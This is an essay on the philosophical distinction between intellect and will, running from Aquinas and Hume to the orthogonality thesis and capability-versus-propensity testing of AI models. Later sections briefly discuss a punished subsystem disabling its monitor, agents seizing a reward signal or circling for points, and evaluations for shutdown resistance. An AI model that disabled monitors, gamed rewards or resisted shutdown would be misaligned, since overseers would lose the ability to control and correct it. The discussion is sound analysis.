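# The separation of intellect from will and its influence on AI alignment

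## Intellect and will, from Aquinas to belief and desire

The separation of intellect from will is the idea that understanding and wanting are distinct powers of a mind, so that two minds can match in one and differ in the other. For example, two chess players can have the same knowledge of chess, see the same threats and recognize the same best move, but want different results. One wants to win. The other has taken a bribe and wants to lose without anybody noticing. She needs her skill to do this, because a player who cannot tell good moves from bad ones cannot reliably lose on purpose.

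For medieval philosophers, the intellect was the power to understand, judge and reason, and the will was the power to want, choose and set oneself to act. Faculty psychology is the wider view that a mind consists of distinct powers, each with its own kind of act. The distinction between intellect and will outlasted the medieval theory, and AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, relies on a version of it. Researchers argue about whether a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and they test what a model can do (its capability) separately from what it tends to do (its propensity).

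"Separable" can mean several things in these arguments, and five questions need to stay apart.

- Are intelligence and goals separable in principle? Perhaps a player of any strength, however far beyond the best human, could want to lose. Perhaps at some level of understanding that combination stops being possible.
- Can an observer separate them from behaviour? A player leaves her queen where her opponent can take it. She may have missed the threat or she may have wanted to lose the queen, and the move looks the same either way.
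- Can a developer separate them in training? Someone who retrains a chess program to lose gracefully to beginners may find that it now also analyses positions badly.
- Are they separate inside a network, the mass of adjustable numbers that makes up a modern AI system? An engineer might find a few numbers that carry the aim of winning, reverse them, and leave the chess knowledge alone. Or the same numbers might carry both.
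- Do they stay separate across models of rising ability? A company might build ten models, each more capable than the last, and find their goals scattered. It might also find all ten drifting the same way.

Answering one of these questions leaves most of the others open. Even if a superb chess player could want to lose, it may still be true that no known way of training players produces one, or that every actual chess program stores its skill and its aim in the same numbers. The philosophers in this history had no neural networks to inspect, and they argued mostly about what is possible in principle and how a mind is put together.

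### Two powers that move each other

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas had a rule for telling the soul's powers apart, and his distinction between intellect and will follows from it. He gives the rule in *Whether the powers are distinguished by their acts and objects*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*. Each power exists for some act, as sight exists for seeing, and acts differ in kind when their objects do. Powers therefore differ when their objects do, as sight differs from hearing because its object is colour rather than sound. To keep powers from multiplying without end, Aquinas counts only differences in what a power responds to by its nature. A coloured thing may happen to be a musician or a stone, but seeing each doesn't require a separate power, because sight by its nature takes in only the colour.

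Aquinas himself raises the objection that people desire the same things they know about, so a rule that distinguishes powers by their objects should yield only one power. He replies, in *Of The Appetitive Powers In General*, that the thing is the same but the aspect differs, because the mind apprehends it as intelligible and desires it as suitable or good. This is a modest basis for the distinction, since it separates two ways of relating to one object but does not show that a mind has two compartments.

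Aquinas derives wanting from knowing. Everything with a nature has some inclination, as fire (in his physics) has an inclination to rise. A creature with knowledge also takes in the forms of other things, so it can incline towards whatever it apprehends, beyond what its own nature fixes. Animals want what their senses show them. Human beings can also want or hate things under a general description that only an intellect can supply. Aquinas borrows Aristotle's example of hating every kind of thief, including thieves one has never met. He calls the will "intellectual appetite" because it is the appetite for what the intellect presents as good. By this definition, a thing with no understanding could have urges but no will.

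The will also influences the intellect. In *Of That Which Moves The Will*, Aquinas points out that a power may need a mover in two respects: its exercise (whether it acts) and its determination (what it acts on). Sight, for example, is sometimes seeing and sometimes not, and when it sees, it may see white or black. The will moves the intellect to exercise, as when people study chess because they want to. The intellect gives the will its determination by presenting something as good to want. Aquinas compares the will to the leader of an army, who intends the order of the whole army and therefore commands the captains, each of whom intends the order of one company.

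Because intellect and will each move the other, their dependence could lead to an infinite regress. To want to think about something, I must first have thought of it, and if that thought needed an act of will, that act needed an earlier thought. Aquinas stops the regress at the intellect in *The will*, another question of the *Summa*. He argues that every movement of the will requires a prior apprehension, but some apprehensions come without any act of will. He traces the ultimate beginning to God.

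Aquinas limits the independence of wanting in two further ways. First, appetite affects choice through judgement, because passion can change what looks good. An angry man finds fitting what he would not find fitting when calm. Second, Aquinas argues that the will cannot help wanting happiness, just as the intellect cannot help assenting to first principles, and that a person can want something only by seeing some good in it. The will is free about particular goods because a person can be happy without this one or that one. The bribed chess player fits this account. She wants the money as a good and wants to lose as a means to it, much as a man who wants to cross the sea must want a ship. But a player who wanted to lose for its own sake, seeing nothing good in it, would be impossible on his account. Although Aquinas distinguishes intellect from will, he therefore does not support the idea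 that any intellect can serve any final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake).

### Whether the will can disregard a judgement

John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan who wrote a generation after Aquinas, thought Aquinas's account left too little room for freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Duns Scotus* reconstructs the disagreement as one about time. For Aquinas, the will has options because the intellect grasps universals. Goodness covers many particular things, so reason may present one thing as good now and another later, and the will can follow each in turn. Scotus held that to will something freely, a person must have the power to will otherwise at the very moment of willing it, not just later. Scholars call this synchronic contingency.

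From this Scotus concluded that freedom belongs to the will in its own right. Aquinas had located freedom in the will but had made reason its cause. Scotus denied that reason causes it, and held that in any free choice the will can accept or disregard the intellect's judgement. His test case was the fall of the angels, whom theologians credited with far better intellects than ours. Anselm had earlier explained the angels' choice by two motivations, an affection for advantage and an affection for justice, and had left it up to them which to act on. Scotus came to treat these as two descriptions of the will. The affection for advantage is the will considered as intellectual appetite, and the affection for justice is the same will considered as free.

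Historians call the two sides intellectualism, the view that choice follows the intellect's judgement, and voluntarism, the view that the will can choose independently of it. Suppose the bribed player judges, all things considered, that she ought to play honestly, and throws the game anyway. An intellectualist will say that her judgement must have changed when she threw the game, perhaps because greed made the money look better. A voluntarist can accept that she kept her judgement and chose against it.

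The labels are only approximate. Aquinas denied that the intellect necessarily moves the will. A lecturer in the Gifford Lectures, a long-running series at the Scottish universities, argues that Scotus doesn't deserve his reputation as an extreme voluntarist, since in his account the will always or almost always acts as the intellect directs. This is compatible with the encyclopedia's reading, because Scotus needed the will only to be able to disregard the intellect's advice, not to do so habitually. The same distinction will matter for machines, where "could have any goal" and "tends to have odd goals" are claims of quite different strength.

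### Whether believing is an act of will

In the seventeenth century, René Descartes moved the boundary between intellect and will by dividing the act of judging between them. He had just argued that God is no deceiver, and in the fourth of his *Meditations* he needed to explain why people with God-given minds still make mistakes. The understanding only presents ideas to the mind, and the will affirms or denies them. An idea by itself is not an assertion, so it cannot be false. Human understanding is limited, but he thought the will has no limits, since one can say yes or no to anything. Error arises when the will affirms what the mind has not clearly grasped, and the remedy is to withhold judgment. Descartes gives the example of his own uncertainty over whether his thinking nature is the same thing as his bodily nature. Since he has no reason yet for either answer, he ought to give neither.

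Aquinas treated the will as the power to want things, and Descartes also gave it the role of assenting to beliefs. He held that very clear understanding strongly inclines the will to assent, and that a person is freest when so inclined, so assent in his theory is not arbitrary.

Spinoza rejected this division of labour in his *Ethics* of 1677, concluding that "the will and the intellect are one and the same." He first denies that the mind has any general faculties. It has only particular ideas and particular acts of affirming, and "the intellect" is related to a particular idea as stoniness is to a particular stone. He then takes an arbitrary affirmation, that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. Nobody can affirm this without having the idea of a triangle, and he claims that the idea of a triangle cannot exist without this affirmation. He infers that the affirmation is nothing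 over and above the idea. Because the example was arbitrary, he extends the result to every affirmation, and since will and intellect are nothing beyond these particular acts and ideas, he concludes that they are the same.

Descartes could answer that people can plainly suspend judgement. Spinoza replies with the example of a child who imagines a winged horse and perceives nothing else. Nothing in the child's mind rules the horse out, so the child will regard it as present. For Spinoza, to perceive a winged horse just is to affirm wings of a horse, and what we call suspending judgement is a further perception, the recognition that one's idea is inadequate. He grants that the will reaches further than the intellect if "intellect" means only clear and distinct ideas, but he denies that it reaches further than perception in general.

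The converse step about the triangle is the weak step in Spinoza's proof. It seems quite possible to have the idea of a triangle without ever having thought about the sum of its angles, so Spinoza has to mean by "idea" something like a full grasp of the thing's nature. His example of the child and the horse is a better argument because it doesn't need that assumption. Spinoza also warns that by "will" he here means the faculty of affirming and denying, "and not the desire by which the Mind wants a thing or avoids it". His identity thesis therefore concerns thinking and believing, and leaves open whether knowing a great deal about chess determines whether one wants to win.

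John Locke, writing a little later in the century, kept both powers. He called a person's ability to perceive and understand the understanding, and the ability to begin, continue or stop thoughts and movements by preferring to, the will. He saw no harm in the names themselves, but he objected when philosophers wrote that the will commands, or that the understanding directs and the will obeys, as if each were a small agent with its own domain. By that reasoning, Locke observed, we should also say that a singing faculty sings and a dancing faculty dances, when in fact the person does these things. He therefore found it senseless to ask whether the will is free, because freedom is itself an ability and only an agent can have one.

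The complaint counts against Aquinas's image of the army leader, but most of what he meant can be restated in terms of what people do. "The will moves the intellect" becomes "people think about some things because they want to", and Locke accepted that a particular thought may occasion a particular choice, or the reverse. But the two words "intellect" and "will" don't justify inferring two mechanisms, because the fact that someone can both understand and want is no evidence about whether she does these things with different parts.

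### Hume on what reason cannot do

Aquinas held that understanding a thing as good is already the beginning of wanting it. David Hume rejected that connection in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He set out to prove that reason alone can never motivate any action and can never oppose a passion in directing the will.

Hume takes the kinds of reasoning one at a time. Demonstration, as in mathematics, deals with relations between ideas and does not by itself move anyone to act. A merchant adds up an account only because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Reasoning about causes and effects is closer to action, but Hume argues that it doesn't supply the motive either. The prospect of pain or pleasure makes us averse or attracted to something, and the feeling spreads to whatever we believe will cause or prevent it. We use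 reason to trace those connections. If we were indifferent to both the cause and the effect, learning that one produces the other could not concern us.

Hume argues that only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse, so if reason cannot produce an impulse, it cannot oppose a passion. The familiar struggle between reason and passion is therefore really a struggle between passions, and Hume concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

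Hume adds an argument from representation. A belief can be true or false because it is a copy of something and can match or fail to match it, but a passion copies nothing. He says that being angry no more refers to another object than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. What cannot be true or false cannot contradict reason, so a passion can be called unreasonable only loosely, when it rests on a false belief about what exists or about which means will work. Without such an error, it is "not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger. Nick Bostrom makes a similar claim about artificial minds in his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

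Hume, like Aquinas, connected wanting to believing. If I want a fruit because I think it is delicious, I stop wanting it as soon as someone convinces me that it isn't. Desires for means also change with beliefs about what those means will achieve. In Hume's view, only desires for things wanted for their own sake cannot be corrected by reason, and his claim still allows experience, illness or upbringing to change them.

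Many people feel that they sometimes act on reason alone. Hume's explanation is that some passions are calm. Benevolence, love of life and kindness to children can guide conduct for years with hardly any felt emotion, and because reasoning also involves little feeling, people mistake these passions for reason. The explanation is plausible, but if a passion need not be felt, Hume can find one behind every action, and it gets harder to say what observation would count against him. An opponent can also reject his premise that reason only discovers connections. Reason defined that way will not motivate, but the two sides disagree about the definition. A follower of Aquinas, who holds that reason also discerns what is good, has no cause to accept it.

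The present-day Humean theory of motivation holds that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, and that a distinct desire is always needed. Neil Sinhababu defends a strong version consisting of two propositions. The first is that action requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and no other mental state. The second is that reasoning can change a desire only if some desire was among the premises. The second bears most on whether intellect and will are separable. If it is true, reasoning from facts alone can never produce a new desire, and a mind could learn everything there is to know without acquiring a final goal.

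### Belief, desire and direction of fit

Hume's "passions" included both desires and states that are primarily feelings, such as grief and joy, which later writers separated. By 1790 Immanuel Kant distinguished three basic powers, for knowing, for feeling pleasure and displeasure, and for desiring. In the nineteenth century the Scottish philosopher William Hamilton gave English readers the labels cognition, feeling and conation, with conation covering both desire and will. On this three-part scheme, a person can enjoy a sunset without wanting anything from it, or pursue a goal without feeling much, as Hume's calm passions already allowed. Twentieth-century philosophers of action then mostly dropped feeling from the scheme and kept belief and desire.

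The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes a common division of mental states into cognitive ones, such as believing, suspecting and expecting, and conative ones, such as desiring, wishing and hoping. Philosophers usually distinguish the two by direction of fit. People should change their beliefs to match the world, but they try to change the world to match their desires.

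Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration of direction of fit in 1957. Sobel and Copp (2001) quote it in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* before attacking the idea. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up with the same words, but if the man's list doesn't match his basket, the mistake is in what he did, whereas a mismatch with the detective's list is a mistake in the list. Whether a list is a plan or a record depends on whether the purchases should match the list or the list should match the purchases. This preserves the useful part of Hume's argument from representation: a desire can be about something, as the shopping list is about butter, without being a copy that aims at accuracy.

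Michael Smith tried in 1994 to replace the metaphor with a test. When a person has a perception that something is not so, a belief that it is so will tend to disappear, while a desire that it be so will tend to last and will dispose the person to bring it about. The test looks well suited to sorting the inner states of an animal or a machine without first relying on its own reports.

Sobel and Copp argue that Smith's test fails because of its appeal to perception. If a perception is only an appearance, it need not overturn a belief. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road still believes the road is dry, because she knows about mirages. The test could require that she accept the appearance as accurate, but that acceptance is itself a belief, so the definition of belief would be circular. They also give a counterexample for belief and one for desire. Jim is so sure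 that 2 + 2 = 4 that no appearance would change his mind, yet he surely believes it. Sue supports whichever football team has been winning lately and stops wanting it to win when it starts to lose, so her desire behaves like a belief under Smith's test.

Reading direction of fit as a rule about how mental states ought to behave does not obviously help distinguish belief from desire. The rule might be that a person ought to believe something only if it is true, but may properly desire what is not yet so. But desires can also succeed, by being satisfied, so anyone who defends this reading must explain how truth differs from satisfaction without relying on the difference between belief and desire.

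Sobel and Copp agree that beliefs and desires differ and are judged by different standards. But they conclude that the best-known attempt to define the difference from outside, by what makes a person lose each state, is either circular or gives wrong answers. Other theories start from action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, the most widely held account is that to desire something is to have some disposition to act. Requiring the person to actually try to get it would be too strict, since someone can crave a yellow mango and not feel like going to the shop. But a disposition leads to action only in the right conditions, and which conditions are right depends partly on what the person believes. Someone who craves a mango but falsely believes the shop has closed can behave just like someone with no craving. Some neuroscientists reject the distinction between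 belief and desire altogether and count desires as a kind of prediction.

### Probability and utility

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, gives belief and desire a number each. An agent's beliefs become probabilities and its desires become utilities, which measure how much it values each outcome. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over every possible outcome *o*, of the probability of that outcome given the action, times its utility:

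EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

On the standard theory, a rational agent picks an action with the highest expected utility. Suppose the two chess players both judge that a solid move gives a 60 per cent chance of a win, 30 of a draw and 10 of a loss, and that a reckless move gives 20, 30 and 50. The honest player values a win at 1, a draw at 0.5 and a loss at 0. Her expected utility is 0.75 for the solid move and 0.35 for the reckless one, so she plays solidly. The bribed player values a loss at 1, a draw at 0.5 and a win at 0. Her expected utility is 0.25 for the solid move and 0.65 for the reckless one, so she plays recklessly. They assign the same probabilities and choose differently only because their utility functions, U, differ.

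The expected utility formula separates belief from desire, as Hume did. Probabilities alone don't determine which action to choose, and any set of probabilities is consistent with any set of utilities. But writing probability (P) and utility (U) as separate terms assumes that they can vary independently, without showing that this is true of any particular mind.

Using the formula does not make one a Humean, either. In 1988 the philosopher David Lewis considered the anti-Humean thesis that the strength of a rational person's desire for something equals the strength of her belief that it is good, and used decision theory to prove it false. *Desire, belief and expectation* (Broome 1991) answers that anti-Humeans never needed that thesis. They can hold instead that the strength of a rational person's desire for something equals its expected goodness, which decision theory permits and Humeans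 should accept too. The two theses differ when goodness varies in amount. I may be nearly certain that a cup of tea would be slightly good, and think an operation has only an even chance of being enormously good. My belief that the tea would be good is stronger, but the operation has the greater expected goodness. So someone who believes in reasons of Aquinas's sort can also use the formula, reading U as the agent's estimate of how good things are. The mathematics doesn't settle whether desire is fundamentally a kind of judgment.

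### How developers make a language model

Most of the recent evidence concerns large language models, which have no P and no U written into them for outcomes in the world. Developers begin with a neural network, a long series of arithmetical operations governed by billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the network reads an enormous body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After training on trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text, whether a proof, a recipe or a threat. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. Developers commonly start with examples of good answers to questions, which train the model to respond like an assistant.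 In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or takes actions such as running code, and a reward function scores the results. The scores may come from people's ratings, from a second model that imitates those ratings, or from an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The result is a policy, a rule for picking the next word or action. All three stages usually adjust the same weights, and developers don't have to mark some of them as knowledge and others as goals at any stage.

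## The orthogonality thesis and the case for independence

Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics for his work on how organisations make decisions, held a view of reason close to Hume's. In *Reason in Human Affairs*, Simon (1983) called reason "wholly instrumental" (quoted in Boris Smus, *Reason in Human Affairs by Herbert Simon*). In his view, reason can help people find means to their ends, but it "cannot tell us where to go".

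Simon thought that people reason imperfectly. He regarded expected utility theory as a model for a god, since it requires a person to have a well-defined set of options and consistent probabilities for everything that might happen. In practice, people attend to one or a few problems at a time, think up some alternatives, gather facts and draw inferences from them, but none of these abilities gives them a goal. Emotion matters too, because it can interrupt people and turn their attention to something more pressing.

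### Measuring intelligence without choosing the goal

If reason can serve any end, one could measure intelligence by giving an agent many different ends and seeing how well it reaches them. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) worked out a formula for this. They condensed dozens of informal definitions into the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...".

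In their set-up, an agent repeatedly sends an action to an environment, which returns an observation and a reward from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the coins, and wins a dollar for a right guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

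The intelligence of an agent π is then a weighted sum of its results in every environment μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they want to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. The sum covers every environment where the total reward cannot exceed 1 and whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

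Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 bits and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores about 0.11, while an agent that earns a perfect 1 in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.001. Legg and Hutter therefore give a very low score to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which excels in one fairly complex environment and is useless elsewhere. Nobody can calculate a real agent's exact score, because no program can compute K in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

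The goals in this formula come from outside the agent. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into each agent, but that would limit each agent to one goal. They also considered explaining the goal in words, but dogs and most machines would not understand them. A reward signal avoids both problems. Whoever designs the environment decides what earns reward, and can change the task without modifying the agent.

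This makes the measure a good illustration of independence but poor evidence for it, because Legg and Hutter assume that every agent wants reward. Their formula therefore measures skill only in agents that want what the environment rewards. The bribed chess player would score terribly at chess, despite seeing every good move, if rewarded only for winning. Legg and Hutter mention the problem in passing when they give the lowest score to an agent that acts at random, "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly".

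Researchers also disagree about whether one number can describe intelligence. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, point out that adding up results across environments assumes they are comparable. A desert ant finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled, which works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest. Pluralists about intelligence conclude that there is no common scale for ranking the ant against other navigators. If they are right, "level of intelligence" is not a single quantity, and we would have to ask separately whether each ability can be combined with any goal.

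### Bostrom's thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the independence claim its present name, the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph, and each point on this graph is a possible agent with some level of intelligence and some final goal. An agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have "more or less any final goal". Bostrom's examples include an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips.

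Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers count having good aims as part of it. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since a man with this preference could still be brilliant at planning how to satisfy it.

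Bostrom's thesis relies heavily on his narrow definition of intelligence. He argues that even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them is bound to act on them, an agent might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to understand them fully. A follower of Aquinas could object, as to Hume, that this describes only part of an intellect. Bostrom and this critic could then agree on the thesis as worded and still disagree about whether that part can become very powerful on its own.

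Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, or enough processing power to connect the goal with its decisions. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

He also considers what happens if Hume was wrong. Hume's theory would help him, since it implies that learning alone never gives a machine a new motive. But Bostrom says that his thesis "does not presuppose" the theory, and he describes three ways in which it could hold even if some beliefs do motivate:

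- An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs incline it to do.
- An agent might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- Engineers might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to belief or desire, and still make it pursue any goal they like.

Bostrom doesn't demonstrate that any of these is possible. But any one of them would be enough for the orthogonality thesis to hold, so an opponent must do more than show that Hume was wrong.

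The comparison with Hume is also the best evidence of where the thesis comes from. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, a longer defence of the thesis, also calls it analogous to Hume's view and cites nothing older than Hume's *Treatise*. There is no similar evidence of a debt to Aquinas or Scotus, so any likeness to their views is best treated as a resemblance rather than a sign of influence. The likeness is also only partial. Scotus thought that the will could disregard the intellect's judgement about what is best, whereas a machine that wants only paperclips may have no such judgement to disregard.

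### A route planner with a new destination

In some programs the separation is easy to see. Imagine a route planner for a small town, with a map that lists these driving times:

| Road | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Depot to market | 2 |
| Depot to bridge | 4 |
| Market to bridge | 1 |
| Market to quarry | 7 |
| Bridge to quarry | 3 |
| Bridge to hospital | 5 |

The program repeatedly takes the nearest place it has not yet processed, checks each road out of it, and records any quicker time to the place at the other end. Starting from the depot, it records 2 minutes to the market and 4 to the bridge. Going through the market cuts the time to the bridge to 3 minutes and reaches the quarry in 9. Going through the bridge reaches the hospital in 8 minutes and cuts the time to the quarry to 6. The program stops when the nearest remaining place is its target.

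If the target is the hospital, the program returns an 8-minute route through the market and over the bridge. If someone replaces "hospital" with "quarry", it returns a 6-minute route that also goes through the market and over the bridge. The map and the search are the same in both cases, and the program finds the short cut through the market equally well for an ambulance driver and a thief dumping a stolen car.

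The swap is easy because the programmer stored the target separately. If she had saved the best routes to the hospital in advance to make the program faster, it would lose that speed when the target changed. The program would fail altogether if someone asked for the prettiest drive, because the map has no information about scenery. So even a program built for swapping goals can use only those that its picture of the world can represent.

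### Armstrong's narrower thesis

Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, agrees that the thesis is trivially true of an AI whose programmers give it a separate utility function. But people and neural networks are not built that way, and he wants an argument that covers them too.

Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient. Others are too unwieldy to use, such as a goal that the agent would need twenty years to check. He sets both kinds aside and defends the claim that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any other final goal. He does not claim that an existing agent could move freely from one goal to another.

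Armstrong's argument starts with agents that need only be possible in theory. One can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, and Hutter's AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run, would maximise whatever signal it received. Armstrong then imagines asking an agent like AIXI to design a physically possible AI that pursues some goal, G. If the agent would succeed, such an AI could exist in our world even though its designer could not.

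Armstrong's next point is more persuasive, since a critic may doubt that the design would succeed. He argues that anyone who thinks no effective agent could have goal G must also think that a rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve G, because the society would be such an agent. That is hard to believe of most goals. But people in such a society might be working for pay or under threat, with G only a means to something else.

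For AIs of about human ability, Armstrong first notes that human motives already range from those of saints to those of serial killers. He argues that people who could build such an AI could probably give it any goal that some human has had. To extend the range further, he points out that a person with a gun to their head will work hard for whatever the gunman wants, with no change in their intelligence. He proposes combining both parties in one program, where one part monitors progress towards a goal G and punishes the other for falling short, so that the whole program pursues G. One worry is that the punished part has a reason to disable the monitor, and may get better at doing so as it becomes more capable. Armstrong expects that a part resembling a human would soon adopt the goal as its own.

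Armstrong thinks the orthogonality thesis is most vulnerable for superhuman AI. People would have to develop such an AI through some process, such as an AI repeatedly improving itself, and that process might lead to only a few goals. Armstrong calls this possibility convergence. His main reply is that an agent pursuing a goal will usually want its successors to pursue it too. Convergence therefore requires that, for the vast majority of goals, every attempt to preserve the goal fails, even when the builder knows about the danger and tries to avoid it. He admits that this reply is weaker against the more modest view that some large categories of goals are out of reach.

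Armstrong also argues from oracles, superintelligent AIs that accurately answer questions about the world. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. That AI would ask the oracle what each available action would lead to and choose the one that best served G, so the two together would be a superintelligent agent with goal G. The argument is valid if such an oracle is possible, but anyone who thinks that great understanding brings its own goals will doubt that people could build an oracle that answers faithfully regardless of how its answers will be used. Armstrong says that his arguments make the thesis more likely to be true of AIs that people could build, but do not prove it.

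### Weak and strong forms

The thesis could be true even if agents with strange goals were very hard to make or had to be defective in some way. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* therefore separates a weak form from a strong one. The weak form is that for any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form is that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve the goal. Yudkowsky does not count goals that no agent could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, against either form.

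He argues for the strong form by imagining that aliens offer people a million dollars per paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips each plan would produce, or searching for a better plan. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have to answer the same questions. *Orthogonality*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument about tiny titanium cubes. For any mind that could work out how to make the cubes for money, there is another possible mind whose actions are directly controlled by those calculations.

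The argument is strong because it starts from the familiar fact that people can be very good at their work without caring about what it produces. But they might not be as good at it without their other desires. A hired chemist brings curiosity to the job, and that curiosity may lead to discoveries that a single-minded paperclip maker would miss. Yudkowsky replies that an agent that understood the value of open-ended research would do it for the sake of paperclips. This reply works if the agent can tell roughly which kinds of research will lead to more paperclips. A less capable agent might do better with curiosity built in, but then paperclips would no longer be its only final goal.

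Yudkowsky says the strong form would be false if a paperclip maker could keep its goal only if some defect stopped it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and this defect limited its intelligence. The weak form could still be true in that case. He also counts any special difficulty in *continuing* to pursue a goal as evidence against the strong form. He expects none, because an agent judges a proposed change by its current goals. For example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people, since he can foresee the murders. Yudkowsky reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano is less sure, and gives a significant probability to the idea that only some tractable goals would survive reflection in powerful AIs, and that these might not include the human-friendly ones.

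Both forms are claims about the whole range of possible designs, so a particular design may suit only some goals. Yudkowsky's example is AIXI-tl, a computable version of AIXI, whose goals can concern only what reaches it through its inputs, such as a reward signal. This weakens Armstrong's first step, because an agent like AIXI that earned reward for making paperclips would pursue the reward, and would have no reason to make paperclips if it found a way to get the signal without them.

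### From possible to likely

Critics of the thesis often accept that strange combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, but object to what people infer from this. Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, accuses advocates of work on AI risk of arguing for a modest claim and then treating a bolder one as established. The modest claim is that almost any set of motives could in theory accompany high intelligence. The bolder claim is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI. Cooper thinks misleading language in the two founding papers encourages this error.

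Two variables can be plotted on orthogonal axes and still be correlated. Every combination of height and weight has a point on such a graph, but tall people tend to weigh more. Readers who take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated" will wrongly think that Bostrom has ruled out any such tendency between intelligence and goals. Armstrong's wording invites the same mistake. He moves from the claim that agents with almost any goal can exist to the claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on goals, which readers can easily take as a claim about what usually happens.

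Defenders can reply that the founding papers include the right warnings. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Armstrong says that the thesis's relevance to AI designers is "mainly limited to a warning" that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. Yudkowsky uses it to support the conclusions that people could build a nice AI and that, if they tried and failed, the AI would not decide to be nice on its own. A claim about what is possible is enough for these purposes, because the opposing view is that a sufficiently intelligent AI *must* be good.

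The reply succeeds for the thesis itself, but both papers also make claims that go beyond it. Bostrom says that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with humanlike values. The thesis does not support this claim, which is about which goals are likely. Armstrong concludes that there are "no shortcuts" to learning an agent's goals, and that one has to investigate them directly. But if intelligence and good goals usually went together, an agent's intelligence would be some evidence about its goals.

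Armstrong offers a little evidence about what usually happens. He lists famous scientists whose politics and ethics varied widely, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, and takes this as a hint that high intelligence has no strong effect on ethics. The list is short and hand-picked, and it includes only humans.

Evidence from machine learning is more relevant. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, notes that developers can train a system to do very well on almost any reward function, provided that the rewards aren't too rare. Some systems trained to play video games have learned to collect points very skilfully by going round in circles forever. Dung takes the reward function as a rough equivalent of a final goal, and infers that skill and goals are independent in such systems. In reply to critics such as Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who think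 that a superintelligence could reconsider its goals, he argues that it might write excellent ethics papers and still have no motive to act on them. But video games are a narrow test, and Dung leaves open whether developers could use an equally wide range of reward functions to train a system that handles many complex tasks in the real world. If only certain rewards produce that kind of ability, then building a very capable AI would already limit the goals it could have.

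## Testing what a model can do apart from what it tends to do

Developers and regulators have practical reasons to test separately what a model can do when someone sets it a task under good conditions (its capability) and what it tends to do when it has several options (its propensity). They can do so without settling the orthogonality thesis. Since 2023, testing the two separately has become a working rule of AI evaluation.

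### From a research proposal to a European code

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out an early version of the rule. The paper, by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres, called for developers to run two kinds of test on powerful models. Tests for dangerous capabilities would show whether a model could, for example, break into computer systems or help to build a weapon. Alignment evaluations would show whether it had the "propensity to harmfully apply its capabilities", including signs such as resisting shutdown or pursuing long-term goals that nobody gave it.

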